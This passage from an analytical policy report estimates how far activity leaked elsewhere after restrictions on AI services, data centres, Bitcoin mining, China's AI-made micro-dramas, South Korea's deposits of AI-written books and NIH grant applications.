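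The papers also differ on which substitutes were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe by then, and that Bard arrived in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. According to both papers, GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, stayed available.

Bonabi and colleagues checked whether developers had switched to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in the fully supported languages and 8.5 per cent in the others. This is what one would expect if some developers had switched, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

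Neither paper counts how many people lost access and how many regained it or found a substitute, so the Italian case shows that displacement happened but gives no leakage rate.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to digitally undress others in photographs. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, this was the first direct action by a state against Grok. Malaysia followed at once (Ng and Tarigan 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*), and the Philippines joined them.

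All three countries had restored access by about 25 January, after the company agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). The blocks therefore lasted about two weeks at most. No usable figures appear to exist on how many people kept using Grok through a VPN, switched to another image generator or stopped making such pictures. Even a count of images before and after the blocks would be hard to interpret, because the company was changing the product at the same time.

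The blocks may have pushed the company to make the changes. But regulators elsewhere were also pressing it, so the timing alone does not show that the three governments caused the changes.

### Limits on data centres

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for power and land. It lifted the pause in January 2022, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four operators. Meanwhile, a new cluster grew across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. The market-research firm DC Byte put Johor's capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and about 1,600 megawatts in mid-2024, although most of the 2024 capacity was still planned or under construction.

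A rough calculation suggests that the pause can explain less than half of Johor's growth, though many accounts attribute the growth to it. Singapore's government approved 768 megawatts on state industrial land between 2016 and 2020. If it would have approved the same amount over the next five years without the pause, then the 80 megawatts it did award fell short by about 690 megawatts. Even if all of that had gone to Johor, it would make up only 43 per cent of the capacity added or planned there.

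The true share could be higher, because the AI boom would have increased demand for sites in Singapore. It could also be lower, because some operators went to other countries or never built at all. Johor also had cheap land and power, and it attracted Chinese companies that wanted to rent American chips abroad. Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok gained many data centres in the same years, so the region would have grown without the pause.

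In Dublin, the grid operator EirGrid has in effect offered no new connections to data centres since about 2021 and does not expect to resume before 2028. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Operators that already had contracts were unaffected and kept building and filling their sites. Annual growth in data centres' consumption slowed from 31 per cent in 2022 to 10 per cent in 2024, as one would expect if the old contracts were running out. The figures cover the whole country and do not show which projects moved abroad.

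In 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centres for a year, and Amsterdam then capped their growth. In 2022, the Dutch government restricted the largest data centres nationwide but exempted two areas in the north. The policy was therefore partly meant to move construction out of the crowded region around the capital, so a high leakage rate within the country would count as a success. As in Dublin, city totals are hard to interpret because previously approved projects continued to open.

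American moratoria are too recent for comparing data-centre capacity before and after. The city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and the Maine bill advanced only in April 2026. Large data centres usually take two years or more to plan and build, so capacity that opened in 2026 mostly reflects earlier decisions.

Counts of cancelled projects are available sooner but exaggerate the effect. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, but only $18 billion of that was blocked. Developers may also propose the same project in several places, so a refusal in one town may not reduce the total built.

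A developer can even continue with a project on the same site after a city refuses it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and redesigned the cooling to use less water. The refusal kept the project off the city's water system, but the project could still use the region's power grid.

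Another way around limits on new construction is to convert existing cryptocurrency mines, which already have land and power, to AI computing. A moratorium that covers only new buildings might not stop this. Listed mining companies have announced over $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

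China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the clearest case of a state forbidding a use of computing. Miners run specialised machines that guess at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer earns bitcoin. Their computing power is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 guesses. Because every miner contributes to one public network, anyone can estimate the worldwide total from its data, but no comparable data exist for AI computing.

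The government announced the ban in May 2021, partly because of energy use and partly to protect its control of money and payments. Rauchs (2021) reports in *Geographic shift* that the whole network's computing power fell by 38 per cent in June. It reached a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, then climbed to 194 EH/s by 21 December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

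Some of the recovery came from machines that had left China. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border and Kazakh mining companies flooded with calls from owners who wanted to relocate. Other machines went by sea to North America, mainly to the United States.

| Country | Share in April or May 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
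|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Cambridge, which gets miners' locations from the pools through which they share rewards. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) relays the Chinese figure for May. The 2026 figures are Philpot's estimates for Hashrate Index, a mining data service, and are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

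China was already losing its lead in Bitcoin mining before the ban. Its share was 75.5 per cent in September 2019. Between then and April 2021, the American share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 per cent and the Kazakh share from 1.4 to 8.2 per cent, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. Attributing the whole later shift to the ban would therefore overstate its effect.

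Kazakhstan was only briefly a refuge for miners. Mining there peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021, and after repeated power cuts the government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered sites. By mid-2026, mining had fallen to about 15 EH/s.

### Hidden mining in China

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 EH/s in September. Miners could hardly have found or built that much hidden capacity in a month. The centre considers it more likely that many had kept mining throughout, using foreign VPNs or proxy servers to hide their location, and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safe enough. They had a financial reason to switch, because a distant server slows the connection and can lose the miner some rewards. Underground miners also used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites.

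In the August data, Ireland and Germany together accounted for over 9 per cent of the world's mining, about 11 EH/s. Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either country, which is another sign that miners were disguising their locations. Some of them were probably in China, though miners elsewhere also hide their locations.

Hidden mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's hashrate at about 145 EH/s in late 2025, and Philpot gives 115 EH/s for mid-2026. Both figures are well above the 71 EH/s of May 2021, mostly because newer machines are much faster. China's share of the world total is a better measure of the ban's effect, and it has fallen by almost three-quarters since May 2021.

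Philpot attributes part of the latest fall to enforcement in Xinjiang. Between the two estimates, China's mining fell by 21 per cent, while the American total fell by 11 per cent as low Bitcoin prices drove out older machines. China's larger fall is consistent with Philpot's explanation. But the same series put China at 125 EH/s in mid-2025, so part of the fall may be noise in the estimates.

### The leakage rate of the mining ban

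Dividing each country's figure by its share gives the network's total, and so the amount of mining outside China:

| Month | China (EH/s) | Outside China (EH/s) | Total (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 71 | 90 | 161 |
| August 2021 | 0 | 121 | 121 |
| January 2022 | 40 | 148 | 188 |

By August, China had apparently lost 71 EH/s and other countries had gained 31, a leakage rate of about 43 per cent. But if 30 EH/s of the mining attributed to other countries was really hidden in China, the ban had removed only 41 EH/s, almost none of it had yet reappeared abroad, and the leakage rate was close to zero. The net reduction is 40 EH/s in either case, because it depends only on the network's total.

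The same calculation for January 2022 gives a leakage rate of about 185 per cent, with 58 EH/s gained abroad and 31 lost in China. This is too high, because mining would have grown even without the ban. From January to May 2021 the network grew by about 3 EH/s a month. On that trend it would have reached 185 EH/s in January 2022, which is almost exactly the actual figure. The rest of the world had therefore replaced everything that China lost, and the leakage rate was about 100 per cent. This holds whatever share of mining China would have kept without the ban.

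A trend based on four months is unreliable. If the network would otherwise have reached 220 EH/s, with China keeping its 44 per cent share, the leakage rate falls to 43 per cent. Higher Bitcoin prices could have produced that growth, although a worldwide chip shortage would have limited it.

The ban served some of China's aims better than others. It greatly reduced the country's share of mining and miners' open use of its power grid, but did much less for the global climate, since miners moved to places such as Kazakhstan. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) cites a forecast made before the ban that global emissions would fall by 0.2 per cent if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining, or rise by 4.4 per cent if they went wherever it was most profitable. The paper's own model assumes that all the banned mining eventually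 reappears elsewhere, so it is not evidence that this happens.

### Why mining moves more easily than AI data centres

Bitcoin's rules practically guarantee that a miner who leaves will be replaced, because the network pays out a fixed number of new coins however many machines take part. When Chinese miners switched off, each remaining machine earned a larger share, which made it profitable to add more. Ibañez and colleagues expect this to continue until total mining returns to its previous level, if Bitcoin's price stays the same. An AI company that closes a data centre may also leave unmet demand, but no rule fixes the total that customers will pay.

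Mining equipment is also easy to install. Miners can keep their machines in shipping containers, need few staff and can operate without a grid connection. A mining executive whom Philpot quotes says miners can switch off at once when power is short, which the AI sites replacing them cannot yet do. A large AI data centre needs a steady supply of power, heavy cooling and fast links among thousands of chips. Its owner may also need an American licence to move the chips to another country.

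AI users, however, can move faster than miners. A developer whose local data centre closes can rent chips abroad without shipping anything, as long as another data centre has spare capacity, and an Italian who installed a VPN could be back on ChatGPT within minutes. Relocating the buildings and power supply is slower. A limit on construction in one country therefore mainly affects where the next data centres are built, while the effect of blocking a service depends on how determined its users are to get around the block.

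### The cases compared

| Limit | Activity removed | Activity gained elsewhere | Rough leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT block | Not counted | Not counted | Unknown |
| Blocks on Grok | Not counted | Not counted | Unknown |
| Singapore's pause, by mid-2024 | About 690 MW | Part of Johor's 1,590 MW | Unknown, possibly up to 100% |
| Dublin's connection limits | Not counted | Not counted | Unknown |
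| China's mining ban, after 3 months | 41 to 71 EH/s | 0 to 31 EH/s | 0 to 43% |
| China's mining ban, after 8 months | 18 to 57 EH/s | 21 to 44 EH/s | About 100%, or 43% if mining would have grown faster |

The mining ban is the only case with a measured leakage rate, because the network's total mining activity is public. But that estimate rose from less than half to about 100 per cent in five months, as machines reached their new sites. Replacement data centres take longer to build than mining machines take to ship, so an evaluation of a data-centre limit after one year would probably find little leakage. It might also find little reduction in activity, because projects with existing permits continue. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in mid-2025, and its mining was 35 per cent higher a year later.

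## China's figures on AI-made short dramas

The main counts of China's AI-made short dramas come from an industry association and from the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), the regulator trying to stop their number from growing.

### The product and the surge of 2026

A short drama, or micro-drama, is a serial made mainly for phone screens, usually with episodes of a few minutes. Popular plots involve domineering bosses, rebirth, revenge and time travel. The format has more than 850 million users in China, according to Xinhua's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026). In *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, 张, 蒋 and colleagues at Peking University (2026) estimated that the industry directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, for a total of 36.85 million days of work. That averages about 53 days per person, so many of these jobs were short.

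AI has cut production costs by about 90%. Xu (2026), in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, cites a Chinese column that puts the cost of a 100-minute title at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,500 to $15,000) with AI, compared with 500,000 to 1 million yuan with actors and a film crew.

Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Short Drama Rules, Removing Thousands of Videos* (2026) reported that platforms released 33,000 short dramas in all of 2025 and 490,000 in the first nine months of 2026, over 90 per cent of them made with AI. By the end of October the total was nearly 550,000, and the NRTA put the AI share above 94 per cent.

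On 5 November an NRTA official described the policy as supporting live-action dramas and regulating AI ones. Xinhua reported the official as saying that regulating AI dramas meant keeping their volume steady and raising their quality, not stopping their development. The official did not say what volume would count as steady.

### The rules in force since September

The NRTA published draft rules for micro-dramas on 24 June 2026 and issued the final version on 30 July. They took effect on 1 September. The full text, in Xinhua's *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行* (2026), covers any drama with episodes shorter than 20 minutes that reaches the public in China. It sorts them into three classes:

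- **Class one** has larger budgets or sensitive subjects, such as politics, religion or the police. The producer registers the project before making it and needs a licence before release. The authorities have 20 days to decide.
- **Class two** has moderate budgets and ordinary subjects. The producer needs a provincial government's approval before release.
- **Class three** has low budgets and ordinary subjects. The platform itself reviews the drama, gives it a programme number and reports it to the authorities.

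The rules leave the NRTA to set the budget limits. Under an earlier system, in force since June 2024, platforms reviewed dramas that cost less than 300,000 yuan, provincial regulators handled those up to 1 million, and the NRTA handled the rest, according to the magazine 新民周刊 (2025). If the new limits are similar, a typical AI drama on an ordinary subject needs only the platform's approval, while a typical live-action one needs a provincial government's. The cheapest works, which account for most of the surge, would then get the lightest review, from companies that earn money by showing them.

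The earlier system already required review before release. Sixth Tone's *China’s Ultrashort Dramas Must Now Clear Official Review* describes a later regulation that formalised the three tiers. The entire surge of 2026 happened while review was required, so a review requirement alone does not hold down volume.

The September rules add a requirement that AI dramas carry a visible label on every episode, which does not limit the number of titles. Platforms must also favour good dramas in their recommendations and may not use algorithms that encourage addiction or overspending. A producer that departs from an approved plot or submits a rejected drama to another authority can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, roughly the cost of one or two AI titles.

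### The eight measures of December

The NRTA began a two-month campaign against vulgar and formulaic micro-dramas on 1 November. One reason it gave was that AI had helped vulgar content return after earlier clean-ups. On 1 December it called the platforms to a meeting in Beijing and set out eight measures, which Xinhua listed:

1. Platforms remove harmful and vulgar dramas, including those that glorify wealth or violence, and clean up their charts and recommendations.
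2. They greatly reduce the share of stock plots such as the domineering boss, rebirth and time travel. Recommendation and search algorithms may not favour these dramas, and platforms must limit how many appear on charts.
3. Children's dramas go to a higher level of review.
4. Platforms stop paying users to watch by the end of the year and remind them more often to take breaks.
5. Individuals upload dramas only through a dedicated channel, and platforms review everything that arrives there.
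6. A person reviews every drama before release, and platforms also bring their existing stock up to standard.
7. Regulators check that platforms have the right licences.
8. Offenders face public criticism or a suspension of new episodes.

The fifth measure closes a gap in the September rules, which let platforms use patrols and emergency procedures instead of a full review for short amateur videos that resemble micro-dramas. A producer could have tried to pass off a cheap AI serial as amateur work.

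The sixth could limit output if reviewers cannot keep up, but the workload looks manageable. At 60,000 titles a month, platforms receive about 2,000 a day. If each lasts 100 minutes, watching them all once takes about 3,300 hours, which is a day's work for about 560 people watching six hours each. Every platform that carries a low-budget drama must review its own version, so more reviewers are needed than that. If each title appeared on three platforms, about 1,700 would be enough. ByteDance, Tencent and the other companies at the meeting could afford that, though smaller platforms might have to accept fewer dramas.

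### The absence of a numerical ceiling

None of these measures sets a maximum number of AI dramas, whether for the country, a platform or a producer. Article 30 of the September rules comes closest, letting the NRTA control the proportion of micro-dramas that platforms show, as well as their timing and promotion, but it gives no figure. Another article requires platforms to grade their content suppliers partly by how many works they publish, but it also sets no maximum. The December order to cut stock plots "greatly" doesn't specify a percentage.

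A ceiling on output could still come. The NRTA says it is speeding up work on detailed rules for applying the September text, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site. For now, the NRTA's numerical target for output is a minimum of 1,000 high-quality micro-dramas in 2026, according to *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (Cui, 2026). That is about one for every 550 titles released by October.

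Local governments also encourage production. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026) announced aid in eight areas. The city helps producers pay for rented computing power and AI models, offers up to 3 million yuan for outstanding dramas, including AI ones, and promises to review the finished version of an ordinary drama within five working days. The prizes reward quality, but the computing aid makes every additional title cheaper to produce, whatever its quality.

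### The release figures

The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted 128,000 new titles in the first quarter of 2026 and 367,000 in the first half. The later totals come from the NRTA: 430,000 by the end of August, 490,000 by the end of September and nearly 550,000 by the end of October. Subtracting each total from the next, as Xu does, gives a monthly rate:

| Period in 2026 | New titles | Average per month | Whose count |
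|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 128,000 | 43,000 | Association |
| April to June | 239,000 | 80,000 | Association |
| July and August | 63,000 | 32,000 | NRTA's total minus the association's |
| September and October | Nearly 120,000 | 60,000 | NRTA |

On these figures, output fell by 60 per cent in the summer and nearly doubled once the rules took effect. The summer figure compares totals from two organisations that count differently, so it is weak evidence for a supporter's claim that the June draft reduced output, or for a critic's claim that output recovered in September.

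The association's and the NRTA's figures for AI-made titles conflict. The association counted about 275,000 AI-made titles among the 367,000 released in the first half of the year, or 75 per cent. Even if every title released after June was made with AI, the total by October would be about 458,000, or 83 per cent of the 550,000 released by then. The NRTA's figure of 94 per cent would mean about 517,000 AI-made titles.

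Neither body seems to have published a definition. Xu suspects they classify animated comic dramas differently. If both count the same titles and the NRTA merely labels more of them as AI, their totals are comparable and the summer drop was real.

The NRTA may instead leave out titles that the association includes. The association's count of titles made without AI jumped from about 6,000 in the first quarter to 86,000 in the second, and production is unlikely to have grown that much. If the NRTA excludes 80,000 of these titles, its total for the first half would be 287,000, and AI would have made 96 per cent of them, in line with the share the NRTA announced. July and August would then have had about 71,500 new titles a month instead of 32,000, and output would have fallen by about 16 per cent when the rules took effect.

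The figures could therefore have either nearly doubled or fallen moderately after the rules, depending on an unpublished definition. Neither result would prove that the rules caused the change, because China has no similar market without the rules for comparison.

It is safer to compare the NRTA's figures with each other. They average about 54,000 titles a month from January to August and 60,000 a month in September and October. The NRTA rounds its totals to the nearest 10,000, so the figure for any one month could be wrong by several thousand. Platforms must also now report every low-budget title to the authorities, which may have made the count more complete. The figures show no sign of a large fall up to October, so they do not support the claim by TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, that the September rules signalled an end to chasing traffic through sheer production volume.

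If "steady" means about 60,000 titles a month, about 22 times the monthly average for 2025, the industry had met the goal before the official announced it in November. The counts end in October, so they don't measure the effect of the November campaign.

### The removal figures

The NRTA has announced several totals for removals in 2026:

| Announced | What platforms removed | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
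| 17 September | All dramas that broke the rules | 68,000 | Titles |
| 6 November | All dramas that broke the rules | 75,000 | Titles |
| 1 December | Harmful and vulgar dramas | 195,000 | Instances |
| 1 December | Formulaic dramas | 280,000 | Instances |
| 1 December | Dramas using stolen faces or voices | 42,000 | Instances |

The September and November totals count titles (*bu*), according to Xinhua and 陈 (2026), in *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成*. The December statement uses *buci*, which counts instances, so a title that three platforms removed could count three times. English-language reports omitted this distinction. For example, Yicai Global's *China Cracks Down on Micro-Drama Boom, Tightens Safeguards to Protect Minors* gives the figure as 195,000 micro-dramas.

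The 68,000 removed titles equal 16 per cent of everything released by the end of August, though some may date from earlier years. Over the next seven weeks, platforms removed about 7,000 more and released roughly 100,000, so the number of dramas available still grew.

If the December figure of 195,000 also counted titles, platforms would have removed 120,000 in less than four weeks, about twice as many as they release in a month. The campaign probably increased removals, but the change of unit makes it impossible to say by how much. The earlier totals also included pirated dramas, which the 195,000 apparently leaves out. The three December figures don't show that platforms removed nearly everything, although their sum, 517,000, is close to the number of titles released by October. The unit changed, the categories may overlap, and the NRTA wrote that platforms "cleaned up" the formulaic dramas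 but that the harmful ones were taken offline.

AI-made titles were over 90 per cent of the dramas that platforms had removed by September and, by the NRTA's count, also over 90 per cent of those released. On those figures, platforms removed AI and live-action dramas at about the same rate, which does not suggest that AI dramas break the rules more often. If the association's lower share for AI is right, platforms removed about 18 per cent of AI dramas and 7 per cent of the others. The conflict over definitions therefore affects the NRTA's main reason for treating AI dramas separately.

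Producers can also re-release removed dramas under a new title or with renamed characters, a practice the November campaign targets. Each re-release may add one to the count of releases, and a later removal adds one to the count of removals, even though the drama isn't new.

### Output and viewing

AI-made dramas were 95 per cent of the titles in the first quarter but drew only about 4 per cent of "core plays", according to the association's figures, which Xu found in a Chinese commentary. The commentary does not define core plays, so Xu treats the 4 per cent as an order of magnitude. If the figures are taken literally, the average live-action drama had about 490 times as many core plays as the average AI drama. The data firm DataEye found an even larger gap around the Spring Festival, when AI dramas outnumbered live-action ones 50 to 1 but live-action dramas had 25 times as many plays in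 total, or about 1,250 times as many per title.

DataEye also counted 221,900 new AI and comic dramas on the video platform Douyin in the first half of the year. Fewer than 1.3 per cent reached 50 million plays, which DataEye uses as the break-even point. Producers appear to make many cheap AI dramas in the hope that one succeeds.

A cap could therefore remove many titles with little effect on viewing. If platforms had refused the less popular half of AI dramas in the first quarter, total plays would have fallen by less than 2 per cent. The companies that supply AI models would have lost far more, because producers pay for computing whether or not anyone watches the drama. Xu makes this point about Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, which by the newsletter's count earns about three-quarters of China's revenue from models that produce something other than text.

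Limits on recommendation directly affect what people watch, so they could matter more to audiences than a limit on titles. There is no sign yet that people are watching less. Users spent 13.3 billion more hours on micro-drama apps in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the data firm QuestMobile reported by Yicai Global. Hongguo, ByteDance's micro-drama app, had 168 million daily users in July, more than twice as many as before. Both figures predate the campaign, and the 4 per cent share for AI is even older and may have risen.

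### Movement to foreign platforms and other formats

The September rules apply only to dramas shown in China, so a producer could release a rejected drama abroad. The government would be unlikely to object to more exports, since the same rules encourage producers to make dramas for foreign audiences and an NRTA official wants the industry to use AI to reach more overseas markets. Chinese companies already hold over 80 per cent of the micro-drama market outside China, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms*.

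No published count compares Chinese AI dramas released abroad before and after September, and the market share figure is from the month the rules took effect. It is therefore unknown how many releases the rules pushed abroad. A rise in exports would be hard to interpret, because Shanghai's subsidies and lower production costs also encourage exports.

Producers in China could switch to series with episodes of 20 minutes or longer, which the September rules do not class as micro-dramas. So far, though, money seems to be moving from long series to short dramas. The business news site Caixin (财新网) reports in *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026) that long series with large budgets and slow production have suffered badly from competition from AI-made short dramas. A strict limit on short dramas might return some investment to long series, but there is no evidence of this yet.

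### Views of the policy

The NRTA argues that cheap imitations and the use of people's faces without permission damage the whole industry's reputation and could drive out better work. The official who announced the November policy said that AI can generate images but not life, and promised to support live-action dramas with money, algorithms and awards. The crowding-out argument is stronger for investment and jobs than for audiences, since live-action dramas still drew nearly all the plays early in the year.

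Yin Jiaxuan, a 25-year-old actor interviewed in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026), now works more at tourist attractions because there is less filming. Yin blames falling investment and changes in platforms' policies as well as AI, and would consider licensing their likeness to an AI company. In the same article, Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher at Nanjing Normal University, says AI lets small teams and individuals make dramas they could not otherwise afford, and calls for clearer rules on how likenesses are used and revenue is shared.

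Small producers have a different complaint, which China Economic Times, a Chinese newspaper, describes as an "efficiency trap" in which AI lowers costs but the profits go to the platforms and the industry becomes more concentrated. Stricter review might make this worse, because large studios can more easily absorb a delay or a rejected title. But it could also help the small studios that remain by reducing the number of competing dramas.

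Critics of the December measures worry about how platforms will recognise a formulaic drama. *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) quotes Guo Xiaowei, a Beijing lawyer, who warns that a wealthy character does not prove that a drama promotes materialism. A platform that fears punishment may remove any drama with a rich hero, since it loses little by dropping one title among thousands. Guo wants every removal decision to name the episodes, the scenes and the rule they broke. If platforms published those decisions, outsiders could also count the removed titles without counting any twice.

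## Caps and exclusions for AI-made books, grant applications and broadcasts

China's regulator can have an AI-made drama taken offline. Public bodies in South Korea, the United States and Canada have set narrower limits. People there can still make and sell AI-generated work, but the state may refuse to buy it, fund it, count it as national content or protect it from copying.

### South Korea's payments for deposited books

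South Korean publishers must deposit each new book, including any e-book with an ISBN, with the National Library of Korea within 30 days. The library's *Legal Deposit* explains that it keeps the books permanently for later generations. The library pays for one copy of any deposited book that is on sale. Its 2022 deposit guidelines treat the list price as the market price, so the payment does not depend on whether anyone else has bought the book.

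The publisher of a printed book supplies two copies and is paid the price of one. An e-book publisher that lets the library make a preservation copy uploads only one file, so it spends almost nothing to deposit a title that cost almost nothing to write.

Luminary Books, a Seoul publisher founded by engineers in 2022, released about 9,000 titles in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *1 year, 1 publisher, 9,000 books*. Critics accused it of using the deposit system to make money. The library refused 395 e-books Luminary submitted between July and September 2025 because they were too short, repetitive or compiled from public material. Library Learning Space (2026), a news site for librarians, reported in February that these were the first AI publications the library had refused.

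Luminary seems to have earned nothing from the scheme. According to a Korean blog post from March 2026, the company said it applied to deposit about 395 titles and received no payment, and the library confirmed this. A blog is a weak source, but its figure matches the number of titles the library refused. If the figure is right, Luminary tried to deposit only about 4 per cent of its 2025 titles.

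The amount at stake depends on the books' prices, so the table uses three assumed list prices. It also assumes that every title was an e-book and that the library paid for one copy of each:

| Assumed list price | 395 refused titles | All 9,000 titles | 9,000 titles as a share of all e-book payments in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 won | 2.0 million won | 45 million won | 17% |
| 10,000 won | 4.0 million won | 90 million won | 34% |
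| 20,000 won | 7.9 million won | 180 million won | 69% |

At 10,000 won a title, the refused titles would have brought in about $2,600 and the full list about $60,000. These sums are small for a government, but one publisher could have claimed the equivalent of a third of the 262.7 million won the library paid for all e-books in 2024. The library's e-book payments had already grown about ninefold since 2016, after adjusting for the scheme running only five months that year. Luminary's surge came later, so most of that growth probably had other causes.

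The library's safeguard against excessive claims applied mainly to price. Under its 2022 guidelines for online materials, staff can ask the publisher of an unusually expensive e-book for evidence such as 20 sales through three booksellers or distributors. Thousands of titles at ordinary prices would not trigger this check.

The same guidelines, issued four months before ChatGPT appeared, excluded e-books of fewer than 50 pages, texts padded with repetition and compilations of public material. The library could therefore reject Luminary's books for their content without proving that AI had written them.

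### The Library Act amendment

On 7 May 2026 the National Assembly gave the library a firmer legal basis for such refusals. The library's director may now refuse material of low preservation value or change the number of copies required, after review by the Library Materials Review Committee. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Deposit of Mass-Produced AI Books Curbed*, a book could previously qualify for payment if it met the formal requirements of a publication.

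The amendment also lets the state reclaim payments that a publisher obtained improperly. News accounts do not describe how officials will calculate or collect these repayments. Luminary says it was never paid, in which case it would have nothing to repay.

The revised Library Act was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Webtoons and Web Novels to Be Preserved by the State*. The article covers a new duty to deposit online comics and serial novels, so the date may not apply to the power to refuse AI-made books. Either way, it is too early for figures on the amendment's effect.

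Accounts of the amendment also differ on its scope. Library Learning Space describes a power to decline AI-generated publications, while The Asia Business Daily describes a test of preservation value that could apply to any book. The library would not need to detect AI to apply a test of value. Officials have not yet decided how they will weigh a human author's planning, editing and checking.

In February the library also promised to inspect more closely publishers that obtain more ISBNs than average, which in effect sets an output threshold for inspection rather than a cap.

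Refusing AI-made books makes the library's collection a less accurate historical record. The library's guidelines describe deposits as an indicator of publishing trends, and a collection without AI-made books would understate how many there were. The library could avoid this by keeping a copy without paying for it, as it already does when a publisher deposits the same e-book in a second file format. But Kim Tae-gyun, who runs the scientific publisher Cocoon Books, told The Korea Times that abolishing deposit payments altogether could damage the industry's finances.

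The amendment may protect the library's budget without reducing the number of AI-made books. If Luminary released 9,000 titles in a year without receiving any deposit money, its output did not depend on that money.

### The six-application cap at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, limits how many grant applications researchers can submit and their use of AI to write them. NIH (2025) reported evidence in a Federal Register notice that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. It did not say how many researchers had done so.

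Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher per year. New projects, renewals, revisions and resubmissions all count, but applications for training and conference grants do not. Applications submitted before that date were exempt, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. NIH assigns each application to a year based on when its advisory councils consider it, in January, May or October, so an application submitted in one year can count towards the next year's limit.

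NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) states that only 1.3 per cent of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, so the cap would have affected few people that year.

The rule on AI text applies no matter how few applications a researcher submits. If AI has "substantially developed" an application or any section of it, NIH does not consider the application the applicant's original idea and will not review it. Applicants may use AI for limited tasks that reduce paperwork. The notice does not define "substantially", so it is unclear how much AI help is allowed between correcting grammar and writing a section.

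NIH uses software to look for AI-generated text, but the notice does not name the software or give its error rate. If NIH detects AI after awarding a grant, it can refuse to cover costs, suspend or end the grant, withhold future awards and refer the case for a misconduct investigation. Universities add their own checks, and UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires lead researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section of the application.

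Researchers may have a strong incentive to use AI anyway. *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* (Griffin, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI-assisted proposals appear to win NIH funding more often but score lower on novelty. Griffin writes for a company that sells grant-writing software. The finding supports NIH's concern about originality, but it also suggests that NIH reviewers have been rewarding the applications the agency wants to discourage.

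### Application numbers since the cap

Total applications have risen since the cap took effect. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 council round, which on NIH's usual timetable was the first full round under the cap. By early September, NIH had more than 35,000 under review for the January 2027 round, at least 4 per cent more, even before the deadlines for small-business grants had passed.

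The cap may still have had an effect, because the total could have been higher without it. But a cap that affects only a few people can have little influence on the total. Suppose 1,000 researchers submit 2,000 applications a year, and the 13 who exceed the limit average ten each. The cap removes four applications from each of the 13, or 52 in all, which is 2.6 per cent of the total. The other 987 researchers can still submit more than before, and AI makes that easier.

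Other causes could also have raised the numbers. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, found that NIH made fewer awards in both the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and researchers who don't get an award often apply again. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 also disrupted the review timetable. NIH's notice does not attribute the record to AI or any other cause.

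The pressure on reviewers has not eased. Review committees normally discuss about half of the applications, but in most meetings for the January 2027 round they will discuss only 30 to 35 per cent. If that share applied to all 35,000 applications, they would discuss 10,500 to 12,250 instead of 17,500. NIH first reduced the share to clear the backlog from the shutdown, then kept it low because of the number of applications.

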